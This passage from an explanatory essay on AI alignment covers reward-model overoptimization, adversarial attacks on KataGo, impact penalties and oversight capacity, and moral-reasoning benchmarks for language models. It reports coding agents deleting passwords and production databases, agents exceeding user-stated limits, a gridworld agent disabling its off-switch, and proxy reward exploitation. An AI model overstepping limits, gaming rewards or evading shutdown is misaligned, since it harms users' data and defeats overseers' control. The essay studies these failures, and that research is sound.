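True quality can also fall without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of several features the models were overusing.

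One common remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a practical direction. But models that learn from the same labels may share mistakes, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of reward models. The paper proposes selecting responses more pessimistically without changing the reward model.

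Another approach is to stop optimizing before the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the position of the peak must depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from, and asks how far developers should optimize for a given number. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a pre-deployment audit that uses the calibration of a reward model's highest scores to warn of trouble in best-of-n selection. The audit still requires an independent check against the truth, which is hard to avoid because nothing in the proxy's scores indicated when to stop in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They also found that a penalty on divergence during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early.

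Developers can also collect new labels on the responses that optimization produces, train a new reward model, and continue optimizing. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score if the coefficients stay the same across rounds. This method is a modern version of Hibbard's revised plan, in which the recognizer kept learning, and both depend on people judging the new cases correctly.

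Researchers were still treating overoptimization as an open problem in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a high reward-model score is not enough without fresh human judgements and adversarial tests. The location of the peak is less certain for the largest reward models in use today, because the fitted values from 2022 only cover proxies with up to 3 billion parameters. The trend in β suggests that the peak should come later for larger proxies.

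### Rings of stones

Reward models are often worse judges than people, so their mistakes might simply reflect a lack of skill. Go is a way to test this, because programs have played it far better than any human for years. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups are safe from capture.

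Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a hand-written rule about when to pass.

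Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a worse flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games when the unpatched KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

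The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. Yet a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspected that its network had learned a shortcut for counting the empty points next to a group. The network passes information between neighbouring points on the board, so it could add up these counts along a chain of stones. In a closed ring, it might count the same empty points repeatedly. He estimated that large rings that matter occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the shortcut would almost always have given the right answer in training.

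### Attempts to repair KataGo

At the end of 2022, KataGo began training on some games that started from positions with such rings. These made up 0.08% of the games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. After several months, the new version, using no search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

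Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

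| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version did better with more search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, gives the attacker's win rate as 27% when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. The version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another attacker got it to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games when it examined 512 positions per move.

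All the attackers from the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, location and what was inside. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find these differences subtle and all the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn to defend against them almost one at a time. Since the vision transformer was also vulnerable, Wu's explanation can't be complete, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

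*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in a neural network that diagnoses errors in quantum computers. Further training cut successful attacks at the network's main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker succeeded at a different weak point.

### What Go shows about skill and concepts

The Go results count against the idea, suggested by Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky, that accurate concepts come automatically with skill. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, but amateurs are better at judging whether rings of stones are safe. Its concept of a safe group lacked a feature that Tseng and colleagues say amateurs learn easily.

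The results are weaker evidence that a powerful AI would have a similar gap in its concept of goodness. KataGo learned from self-play, so it never saw a person explain why a ring was in danger, whereas a language model has read millions of explanations of why things are bad. The attackers could also query a copy of KataGo's network as often as they liked, which is an unusual advantage. Ordinary players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. The defences also made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

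More search made KataGo harder to beat, but more search against a reward model eventually made responses worse. When KataGo looks further ahead, it sometimes reaches the position where the attacker captures the ring, and the rules of Go then determine who has lost the stones. An agent that compares more plans for cleaning a disk only gets more scores from the same reward model. If the model undervalues wedding videos, the additional scores will contain the same error.

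### The most face-like image

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace doubts that small errors in a learned concept need to be disastrous. She gives the example of human faces, which are complicated. Somebody who tried to define a face in words would probably forget the eyelashes or the groove above the lip. Yet systems that learned from photographs generate faces that look right to people, even though their concept of a face surely differs from ours in some details.

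Critics replied by asking about the most face-like image that a search could find. A face generator normally produces typical faces, which corresponds to n = 1 and a divergence of zero. Searching for the image that a face recognizer scores highest is a different task. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images to score highly on a network that classified everyday objects. People saw static or abstract patterns, but the network placed the images in familiar categories with more than 99% confidence. Classifiers have improved since then, but the curves for reward models have the same cause.

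Each side is right about the tasks it has in mind, and most real tasks fall in between. Picking the best of n samples makes no outcome more than n times as likely, so a mild search over a good generator is fairly safe. If one generated image in a million is a monstrosity that the recognizer scores very highly, picking the best of 100 produces it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Grace's argument therefore works well for an AI that chooses among a few options, each roughly what a decent person would do, but less well for an AI that has to find a plan no person would have thought of.

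Generated faces are also easy to check. Anyone can see at a glance that a face has three nostrils, and a bad picture does no harm. But someone who reviews an agent's plan to reorganize a hospital's records may not notice a mistake in it for years.

### Systems that don't look for the highest score

Soares mentioned in a footnote that it seemed promising to build systems that don't push so hard in whatever direction they move. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, went further in a series of 2022 essays, including *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. He argued that a system can act on a concept without searching for whatever fits it best, and that builders therefore don't need an evaluator that stays reliable under such a search.

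People seem to act on their values without searching for the plan they would rate highest. A father who cares about his daughter doesn't go through every possible plan to find the one that would most strongly convince him that she is happy. If he learned of a drug that would convince him of this whatever happened to her, he would avoid it, because he cares about her and not about his own verdict. Turner thinks an AI's learned values could likewise influence which plans it thinks of and which it rejects. But an agent designed to find the plan that its evaluator rates highest has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. Turner advises avoiding that design instead of trying to make the evaluator perfect.

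Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments pose a difficulty for this argument. The language models didn't compare plans before answering, but training them towards higher proxy scores still eventually lowered their true quality. So the training process can put pressure on a concept even if the finished system does no searching. Turner could reply that moderate training did improve the models, and that developers can stop in time. But to stop in time, developers need some way other than the proxy to see when quality starts to fall.

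A different problem arises if the system searches hard for something else and uses the learned concept only to reject bad plans. Suppose that 1% of the clean-up plans an agent thinks of would destroy something important, and that a check based on its concept of "files that matter" misses one in a thousand of these. If the agent considers five plans, the chance that a destructive one gets through is about one in 20,000. If it considers a million, about ten get through. If destructive plans are faster because they skip the backup, and the agent chooses the fastest remaining plan, it will almost certainly choose one of those ten, even though it never searched for plans that its concept would misclassify.

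Turner's best answer is that the 1% is too high. If the agent cares about the owner's files, that should affect which plans it thinks of, just as a considerate house guest doesn't draw up plans that involve burning the furniture. If one plan in a billion were destructive instead of one in a hundred, the chance that a million plans include a destructive one that gets past the agent's concept would fall to about one in a million. The argument then depends on how rarely the agent thinks of destructive plans, which is hard to establish by testing. Testers who read 1,000 plans and found no destructive ones could be 95% confident only that the share is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million plans would still include about three destructive ones that get past the agent's concept.

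## Learning to have a low impact

An agent that rejects plans because they would destroy something important needs to know what is important. Its builders could try something that looks easier and ask it to change as little as possible beyond what its task requires. Arbital's article on low impact gives the example of an AI told to paint every car pink. The AI could use ordinary paint, or it could use microscopic machines that paint the cars and then keep copying themselves. Both would complete the task, but the machines would also have a large effect that the task doesn't require.

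According to the article, low impact might also be easier to teach than a list of bad effects. A list protects only what somebody thought to include, so it can fail as soon as the AI becomes able to affect something new. An instruction to disturb few things would also protect whatever was left off the list.

Every action disturbs almost everything a little. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, contrast changes that hardly matter, such as the US president's atoms being slightly to the left of where they would have been, with changes that do, such as an AI eliminating all humans. A measure that only adds up physical changes can get this distinction badly wrong. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the subject, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, so that within a billion years the planets' orbits are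 noticeably different. Killing every human would count as a trivial change compared with that much displaced mass. Naiff and Goel conclude that measuring impact requires specifying what is relevant to humans. If so, learning low impact would share much of the difficulty of learning goodness.

### Measuring impact without values

The formal work on low impact looks for a measure that doesn't mention human values but still comes out large for anything catastrophic. Armstrong and Levinstein subtract a penalty from the AI's score for its task:

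U = u − μR

Here u is success at the task, R is the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by doing the task enormously well. To measure R, the AI compares the world in which it is running with the world in which nobody managed to switch it on. (They suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the second world has a definite probability.)

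The comparison uses millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that the AI's existence makes to the probability of any combination of their values. The variables need not be important. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that they are so numerous and varied that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. They admit that an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value it chose, so the measure has to prevent the AI from gaining that control.

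Arbital describes other ways such a measure could go wrong. An AI that cured cancer might kill as many people as it saved, to return the death rate to what it would have been without the cure. If two AIs are each ready to do a job if the other fails, each can calculate that its own actions make almost no difference.

Later researchers tested simpler measures on small grids. Imagine a robot in a room of six squares:

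| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | robot | vase | charger |
| **Bottom** | empty | empty | empty |

The robot gets one point when it first reaches the charger. It can go straight there in two steps, smashing the vase, or go around the vase in four.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many possible states of the world an agent has put out of its own reach:

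impact = (1/N) Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. The state the agent has produced is s, and s′ is a baseline state for comparison. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can still get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The room has eleven states, six with a broken vase and five with a whole one, because the robot can't stand on the square of a whole vase. If the robot waits, it can still reach all eleven, since it could smash the vase later. If it smashes the vase, it can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, so the impact is 5/11, or about 0.45. A step down has an impact of zero, so the measure distinguishes the two actions without anyone having to tell the robot that people like vases.

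The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the agent instead compares the world with one where it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break.

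A baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action avoided both problems, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can miss some effects. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car would count as no impact compared with the crash.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task, and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

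PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximizes

task reward − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for every step the vase is whole, and the other for every step the robot spends in the bottom left square. Each step counts 90% as much as the one before it, so a goal that is met on every step from now on is worth 10 points, and one that is a step away is worth 9.

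| First move | "Vase is whole" | "Robot is bottom left" | Penalty | Penalty ÷ 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, through the vase | 0 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 0.57 |
| Down | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |

Summed over the whole journey in the same way, the direct route scores 0.90 − 0.66λ and the detour scores 0.73 − 0.17λ. The robot smashes the vase if λ is below about 0.35, goes round it if λ is between 0.35 and 4.3, and never moves if λ is above 4.3.

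The step down earns a small penalty even though it brings the robot closer to one of its goals. The measure deliberately counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this.

The auxiliary goals don't have to involve vases. If a goal assigns a random value to each of the eleven states, losing access to five of those states will usually change what the robot can achieve. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect in one of their tests. Across five small grids, an agent using this method with a perfect model of its surroundings got the best result every time, which included leaving its own off-switch alone. A standard agent failed on three of the grids. A version without the model disabled the off-switch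 because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. The agent's task gave it no reason to spare the green cells, so the researchers counted damage to them as a side effect. With one automatically generated auxiliary goal, the agent did 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as much damage as a standard agent on four tasks. On the task where it did 39% as much damage, it also earned 11% more reward. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

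These results show that a penalty with no information about human values can prevent some harm, at least in small games. But the penalty can't distinguish between two changes that differ only in what they mean to people. Deleting a wedding video and deleting a test clip of the empty hall each make one file unreachable, and a random goal is equally likely to depend on either file. Krakovna and colleagues recognize that people care much more about some states than others, and suggest that an agent could learn from human feedback how much weight to give each state, but the agent would then again have to learn what matters to people.

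Both measures also have a loophole, because they cover only what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report an argument that a powerful agent could build a second one, outside its control, and let that one gain the power instead.

### What "big change" is good for

Krakovna and colleagues doubted that an agent could reliably learn from human oversight to avoid side effects, and expected a built-in penalty for them to be more robust. Christiano took the opposite view in an exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's article. He imagined an agent that predicts whether a person would call a change problematic if asked, and doesn't make the change if the answer is probably yes.

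Christiano mainly argues that such an agent can be useful without mastering the concept of an important change. Suppose it can learn only the simpler concept of a big change. If 1% of big changes are important, it could assign every big change a 1% chance of being important, and a reasonable learner should predict at least that well. People would therefore gain nothing by working out a measure of impact themselves and teaching it to the agent separately. He added that learning has a better track record than working things out by hand, and that low impact doesn't seem to have a neat definition.

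For example, suppose a job involves 1,000 big changes, ten of them important. An agent that knows only which changes are big can catch all ten by stopping to ask about all 1,000, but that means asking 100 questions for each important change.

This doesn't help with important changes that are small. An agent that knew only about big changes would delete, without asking, a tiny text file containing the key to someone's savings. Christiano claims only that the learner does at least as well as a rule about big changes would.

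Even that claim covers only cases like those in training. While trying to pin down what Yudkowsky was worried about, Christiano himself raised the possibility that a predictor might drop "big changes are suspicious" in favour of a rule that works better in simple environments and worse elsewhere. For instance, an agent trained on students' laptops might learn that nobody minds losing a folder called "old", which would be a bad rule on a hospital server.

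Yudkowsky replied similarly that he expected a concept learned from labelled examples to have some peculiar shape that nobody had noticed, and to fail "the next time its option set expands", especially if a planner was searching for plans that the concept would allow. He said he would be much less worried if people could train a simple concept that covered everything an AI shouldn't do, still allowed very useful actions, and held up under strong optimization pressure. He wanted to understand the core of low impact explicitly so that people could check what the AI had learned against it.

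Christiano thought that an agent that predicted badly would still be safe if it accounted for its own uncertainty, because it would suspect that people might object to many changes and would act carefully. Yudkowsky replied that people could check only a limited number of those changes. In his example, ten checkers can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy. If the agent's estimates put the catastrophic act 1,000th on the list of changes to check, he wrote, the checkers will miss it if the agent is allowed to do anything at all.

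The team can do 40 detailed and 400 quick checks a day, or 440 in all. With one fixed list, it would reach the 1,000th item on the third day, so an agent that did nothing until then would be safe but slow. If the agent produced a new list of 1,000 items every day, the team would never reach the 1,000th. Only the top 40 items get a detailed check, so a quick check would also have to be enough for the rest.

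The longer the list, the more accurate the agent has to be. With 1,000 items a day, it only has to rank the catastrophic act in the top 44%, but with 100,000 it has to rank it in the top 0.44%. A more capable agent will probably make more changes but also rank them better, and neither man estimated which effect would be larger. The two had similar views on how to use impact, though. Yudkowsky's article suggests that if nobody can find a measure good enough to steer an AI, people could still use a weaker one to decide which parts of a plan to ask the operators about.

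### Knowing what the overseer would call important

Another argument about Christiano's proposals, made in a separate online discussion, concerns what a system needs in order to know when to check with people. In this argument, a system is high-impact calibrated with respect to an overseer if, whenever the overseer would consider an action high-impact, the system also classifies it as high-impact with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small.

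ε has to be very small. If it is one in a thousand and the system comes across 1,000 high-impact actions, the system would have a 63% chance of missing at least one, assuming its errors are independent. The definition also sets no limit on false alarms, so a system that called every action high-impact would be perfectly calibrated but would give Yudkowsky's ten checkers more actions than they could review.

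The argument is that the system has to learn what counts as high-impact from examples and apply it in unfamiliar situations. To do that reliably, it needs the overseer's concepts, which means sharing part of the overseer's ontology. A system whose "brain" starts out very different from a person's won't be able to model those concepts unless it is much more intelligent than the person, and by then it is too intelligent to trust. A programmer's assistant with slightly wrong concepts does little harm, because the programmer can go back to an earlier version of the code, but a new chief executive with slightly wrong concepts can ruin the company.

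Christiano disagreed with several of these steps. He agreed that sharing the overseer's concepts is one way to generalize robustly, but not that it is the only way. He also thought that an AI could make a bad mistake by failing to recognize a morally important decision and still not resist correction.

The claim that an AI would need superior intelligence to learn human concepts because its "brain" differs from ours looks weaker now than it did before large language models. Models trained on human text have learned broad categories much like ours while still being worse than people at many tasks. The evidence about fine distinctions is less reassuring. Those who made the argument also noted that human judgements of what is high-impact are often wrong. A system that matched its overseer's judgements perfectly could therefore miss the same disasters.

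### Side effects in recent agents

Language-model agents largely learn what matters from human text and feedback, as Christiano preferred, and work on their side effects has changed accordingly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how researchers built penalties for irreversible changes when they trained agents by reward, but have mostly looked for risky behaviour in language-model agents at the evaluation stage. One exception is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers.

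The recent tests resemble the disk-cleaning example. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested destroyed the passwords.

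Qu and colleagues ran the full benchmark's 500 scenarios about 7,500 times in total. In one comparison, they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same tasks with and without a paragraph stating what it was allowed to do. It went beyond its task in 0.0% of cases with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. The 0.0% is weak evidence that the agent understands what matters, since it could simply have followed the paragraph. The runs without the paragraph test that understanding better, and they are closer to ordinary use because people rarely list everything an agent should leave alone.

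Qu and colleagues also ran the same model in different products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the software around it. The model's knowledge of passwords and backups is the same in every product, so a missing concept can't explain that range and may not explain the 17.1% either. Most of the difference was between products that let the agent carry on by default and one, OpenHands, that stops to ask. The lower figure doesn't prove that the model had the concept, because stopping to ask protects a file whether or not the model understands why it matters. Asking also takes up people's time. If each job required one question, Yudkowsky's ten checkers could deal with 440 jobs a day.

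A more direct test would be to show a model the record of its own run and ask whether any step was dangerous. If a model deleted the passwords but objected to the deletion when it read the record, it would have had the concept without using it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions a benchmark, R-Judge, that tests whether models can recognize risky behaviour in records of this kind.

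Qu and colleagues also cite accidents outside the laboratory. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the main database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored beside it. These agents had probably learned that a company's live database matters, since their training text includes so much about looking after databases. They may have failed to act on what they had learned, or failed to predict what their commands would do.

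*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) argues that language-model agents mostly lack a forward model, which predicts the state an action will lead to, including its indirect effects, before the agent acts. An agent could correctly identify which records matter and still lose them because it didn't predict that changing one database would delete them from another. More training on what people value wouldn't fix this. GPT-5.6's accidental deletions of home directories look like a similar failure.

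In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger models avoid the side effects that weaker ones cause. They took coding tasks with automatic checks and had a model make small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions, up to five times per task, until an agent completed the task but also did some damage. They kept 150 of the 1,046 tasks this produced, then ran four stronger agents that had not been used to create them. On average, these agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the damage. The share of tasks completed with damage was 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 54% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 56% for Claude Opus 5 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

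Chen and colleagues deliberately collected tasks on which an agent had already caused harm, so their results don't estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use. The results do show that mistakes found with weaker models often carried over to stronger ones. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a concept can work well on ordinary cases and still have faults that a search will find. But Chen and colleagues searched over instructions, and Yudkowsky was mainly worried about an AI that searches over its own plans.

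It isn't always clear that the agent got the concept wrong. One task is to write a script that appends the contents of one file to another, numbers all the lines and doesn't append the same text again when rerun. An agent met the last condition by emptying the first file after copying it. The benchmark counts this as harm because the user never asked to change that file. But no text was lost, since it was all in the second file, and some users wouldn't mind, though others might need the original. An agent that understood low impact well would notice that it couldn't tell whether this user would mind, and would either ask or leave the file alone.

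Agents seem to find it hard to learn to ask when they are unsure. *Small agents should know what their tools do* includes tasks where the user could mean more than one contact, and none of the trained versions learned to ask on new examples of these tasks. Christiano's cautious agent depends on this habit, because its safety comes from stopping when it is unsure. An agent that represents its uncertainty but guesses anyway gains little safety.

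Ambiguity is less of an excuse when users state the limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents security-testing tasks in which the user says which systems they may touch. It first runs each scenario without limits to see whether the agent can do the task, then runs it again with them. When the only way to reach the goal was to exceed the limits, agents did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. These agents probably understood the limits and gave the goal more weight, since occasional misreadings of which systems were off limits are unlikely to explain violations in two-thirds of runs.

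Some evidence from inside models points to the same kind of failure. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents navigating small worlds described in text, and estimated the agents' beliefs about their situation from their reports and internal activity. The agents often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. When the researchers transplanted the opening of an agent's reasoning from one decision into another, its action tended to follow the transplanted reasoning. The finding means that a bad action is weak evidence that an agent lacks a concept, but it doesn't show that agents represent what matters to people, because the facts tested were about positions on a grid.

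Greater capability may not close this gap by itself. *ScopeBench* reports that models with very similar capability scores differed significantly in how well they kept to the stated limits. If this holds more widely, developers have some control over whether an agent respects a boundary it understands, but they can't rely on greater capability to make it do so.

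## Learning goodness and acting on it

A system could have an accurate concept of goodness and not act on it. Researchers have much more evidence about whether models have the concept than about whether they act on it, because they can ask a language model moral questions and compare its answers with people's.

### How well models judge right and wrong

ETHICS, a set of test questions from 2020, measures how well models predict moral judgements that most people share. Delphi, a 2021 model, learned to make moral judgements about everyday situations from about 1.7 million examples of people's judgements.

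Newer tests also examine the reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) consists of 1,000 moral dilemmas, some facing a person who wants advice and others facing an AI agent. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for a good analysis of these dilemmas. The criteria are weighted from −3 (would ruin an answer) to +3 (essential), and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. Models' skill at maths, code and science did not predict how well they did on the test.

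The best models scored about 70%, which looks poor for questions with no single right answer. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the experts and the models had done different tasks, because the experts had listed everything relevant to a dilemma while the models had written an essay about it. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write lists for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how much of the experts' lists the models' lists covered.

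| Model | Score of its essays | Score of its lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The essay scores may also understate the models' ability. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's rule about how general the criteria should be, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Human experts didn't score very highly either, averaging 53% to 55% in *MoReBench* when they wrote careful analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas.

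The small models' results are harder to interpret. Mistral 7B is tiny by current standards, yet its lists covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Perhaps even small models can identify nearly everything that matters in a dilemma, or perhaps the check is too lenient to distinguish a good list from a vague one. A list can include "the patient's wishes" without indicating how much weight they should have against the patient's life. Zhu and Lazar also report that for every consideration the experts listed and the models missed, the models listed 2.26 that the experts missed. But GPT-5.4 helped do the counting, and its own lists had the highest ratio, 4.44.

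Models probably know most of what is morally relevant in a typical dilemma, but they are less reliable at turning it into a verdict. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several models 22 realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when following a moral rule conflicted with doing the most good, they had a stronger omission bias than people, usually preferring inaction to action.

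In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded. If someone's colleague is falsifying his expenses, for example, a model with this bias leans towards "no" whether the person asks "Should I report him?" or "Should I keep quiet?" People did not show this bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in more naturalistic cases.

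In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Zhu and Lazar are sceptical of the pessimists, but they cite a 2026 finding by Shaw and colleagues that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

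### Whether the judgements form a ranking

A model that weighs one wrong against another should choose consistently. If it judges physical harm worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disobedience, it should judge physical harm worse than disobedience. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of short stories, each about a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. Each model judged six sets of stories, ranging from the most to the least severe, and saw every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

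The model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles in 36 of the 60 sets. It gave at least 90% probability to the answer that the ranking required in only eight sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with answers that fitted a ranking in ten of its 12 sets and met the 90% threshold in six. But when Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the stories, the ranking or its violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from being ranked the worst violation to the second least bad.

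These results are less damning than they sound. There are 21 ways to pair seven principles, so a model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking with probability

7! / 2^21 ≈ 0.0024

or about once in 400 sets. Something in the models must order these wrongs, though the order of the stories can easily disturb it.

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people had ranked them in an earlier study. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact, because for three of the models the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. But averaging can also remove a bias. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of calling story A worse than story B, and whichever story comes first gains 20 percentage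 points. The chance of calling A worse will be 75% when A comes first and 35% when B does, which are opposite verdicts, but the average is the original 55%.

The averages may therefore reflect a real and fairly human ranking. But an agent that meets each choice once, in one order, and acts on its first answer may not follow that ranking. Developers could reduce the problem by having the agent consider every choice in both orders. Letting the agent reason first might also help, because Wasson and colleagues read each answer from the first token, before the model could reason.

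Many of these disputes depend on a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026 between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's contributors works, reports that they think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Competence matters for robustness because a model that condemns a theft for what the victim lost has a reason it can apply in an unfamiliar case, whereas one that condemns it because the story resembles other stories about theft may not.

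### What GPT-4's answers showed

By the time of these studies, people had been arguing for years about what an AI's good answers to moral questions would prove. GPT-4, released in March 2023, usually answered such questions sensibly and did what its users meant, not just what they literally said. Later that year, Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before.

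Barnett's argument was about what MIRI had called value identification, the task of obtaining a function that people can query to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A system that understands human values might still be useless for this task, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when people ask, and Barnett thought it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be bad at understanding human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

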